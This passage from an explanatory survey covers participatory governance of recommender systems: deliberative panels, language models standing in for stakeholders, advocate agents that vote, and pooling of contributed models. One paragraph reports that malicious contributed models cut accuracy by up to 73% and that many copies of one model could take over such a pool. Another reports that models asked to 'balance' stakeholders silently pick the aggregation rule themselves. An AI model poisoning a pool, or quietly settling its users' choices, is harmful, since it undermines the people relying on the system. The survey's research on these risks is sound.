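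Ovadya and colleagues would send only some decisions to a panel. They think the case for one is strongest when a decision affects third parties who can't easily opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify convening one. A user's list of muted words doesn't meet these conditions, but how much a large network's ranking counts replies probably does, because it affects what writers earn and how people who never use the network hear about events. They warn, though, against binding a company to a panel's decisions if its members are poorly informed or easy to manipulate.

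### Language models in place of stakeholders

Panels and workshops are slow, so some researchers have suggested simulating the participants. *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion* (Agnew, Bergman and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 16 proposals to use language models in place of people in research or product development, including three commercial products. Fourteen mentioned speed or scale. Eight mentioned cost, and one of them estimated that a model was about thirty times cheaper than online crowdworkers. Half mentioned the hope of more diverse data, and several mentioned sparing people harmful tasks. Ten were clearly in favour of substitution and only one was clearly against it.

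Agnew and colleagues argue that replacing participants with models undermines three purposes of participation: representing people's interests, including them in decisions, and giving researchers the understanding that comes from dealing with them. Better models might weaken the objection about representation but can't resolve the one about inclusion, because a borrower gains no influence over the outcome when a simulation attends a meeting in their place.

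Even if the only goal is accurate information, simulating stakeholders works least well where real participation has been most useful. If the Pittsburgh staff had written the instructions for a simulated volunteer, the simulation would probably have repeated their mistake about short trips. A simulation could still help test a workshop's questions beforehand, as long as real people then answer them.

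The models in Pittsburgh were stand-ins too, but each represented one real person. Even these models preserve a person's views at only one moment, a problem that Delgado and colleagues raise. A researcher on a resource allocation project told them that participants began by thinking of their own access to resources and later wondered whether they should consider poverty. The researcher compared modelling such views to "trying to hit a moving target."

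Newer designs give each stakeholder group an agent, a language model instructed to argue for that group. In the travel example in *Fair Agents* (Forster, Müllner and colleagues, 2026), one agent represents the traveller, another represents hotels and restaurants, and a third represents outside interests, such as those of residents who want fewer tourists. Each agent ranks the destinations, and a voting rule such as Borda combines the rankings. Forster and colleagues prefer voting to open negotiation between agents because language models tend to conform, can favour whichever agent responds first, and may defer to the more articulate agent.

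Their framework has not yet been tested, but they summarise related experiments. When instructed to recommend fairly, a single language model suggested newer items from more genres, but its recommendations were significantly less accurate. In another comparison, mediation by a language model could favour marginalised groups, while a numerical rule tended to favour the highest total benefit. That comparison used synthetic stakeholders, so it is better evidence about the two procedures than about what people want.

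The results also depend on who writes the agents' instructions. Forster and colleagues would draw on existing research, surveys, interviews or co-design, which are very different sources. An agent for residents might send tourists away from a crowded old town and into a quiet district where nobody consulted the residents. *PCN-Rec* (2026) shows this dependence more clearly. One agent argues for what suits the user, a "policy agent" argues for rules such as a minimum number of little-known items, and a third model proposes a list. Ordinary software then checks the list and releases it only if it follows the rules. This check can guarantee that a list contains three little-known songs, but someone still has to choose that minimum.

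Leaving the compromise to a language model can also hide a decision about how to combine people's preferences. Suppose one friend rates a thriller 10 and a comedy 5, and another rates them 2 and 6. The thriller has the higher total, 12 to 11, but the comedy leaves the less satisfied friend better off, with 5 instead of 2. Du (2026), in *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?*, gave three recent language models 1,200 sets of ratings in which the option with the highest total differed from the option that was best for the least satisfied person. Half of the sets were invented and half came from real film ratings.

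When nobody said who should decide how to combine the ratings, the models recommended one option in 93% to 98% of cases. When the users said they wanted to decide this themselves, the models almost never picked an option, and instead explained the alternatives and asked the users to choose. All three models could apply either rule perfectly on request, but they differed in what they chose on their own. An operator who asks a model to "balance" its stakeholders is therefore letting the model choose the rule, perhaps without noticing. One sentence in the instructions was enough to return that choice to the users, at least with two users and five options.

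In *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) let many groups contribute their own models instead of simulating those groups. They wrote to 236 researchers, received 61 small language models trained for different purposes, and combined up to 32 of them in 14 ways. Some methods had the models revise one another's answers, and others merged their parameters. Across 15 tasks, the best combinations scored 17% higher on average than Llama 3.1 405B, a model more than twice the size of all 32 together. The comparison used large models from around 2024, to match the contributed ones, so it does not show how such a system would perform against the best models of late 2026.

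The results on values are more relevant to recommenders. In one test, models had to identify which values bear on a situation and whether the situation supports or opposes them. The best combination of models got 77% right, while the two largest conventional models got 54% and 56%, and always giving the most common answer would have scored 50.5%. Among pools of eight models, the most varied scored about 14% higher than the least varied. A slider tool that used a varied pool to read posts might recognise values that a single model misses, though nobody has tried this.

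Open contribution creates the same fake-account problem that Tournesol faces. When two of eight models were malicious, the accuracy of a system that picked one model for each question fell by up to 73%, because it kept picking the malicious ones. Someone who contributed many copies of one model could take over such a system completely. Methods that combined all the models' work were less affected.

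This is also a narrow kind of participation, because every contributor was an academic who took part by agreeing to the use of an existing model. Feng and colleagues assembled and ran the systems themselves, and they say they did not build any collective governance. They suggest that the contributed models could eventually vote by the Borda rule, as the models in Pittsburgh did. Contributors can already withdraw a model, and the remaining models still work without it, whereas people whose clicks or labels have gone into a single large model usually can't take them back.
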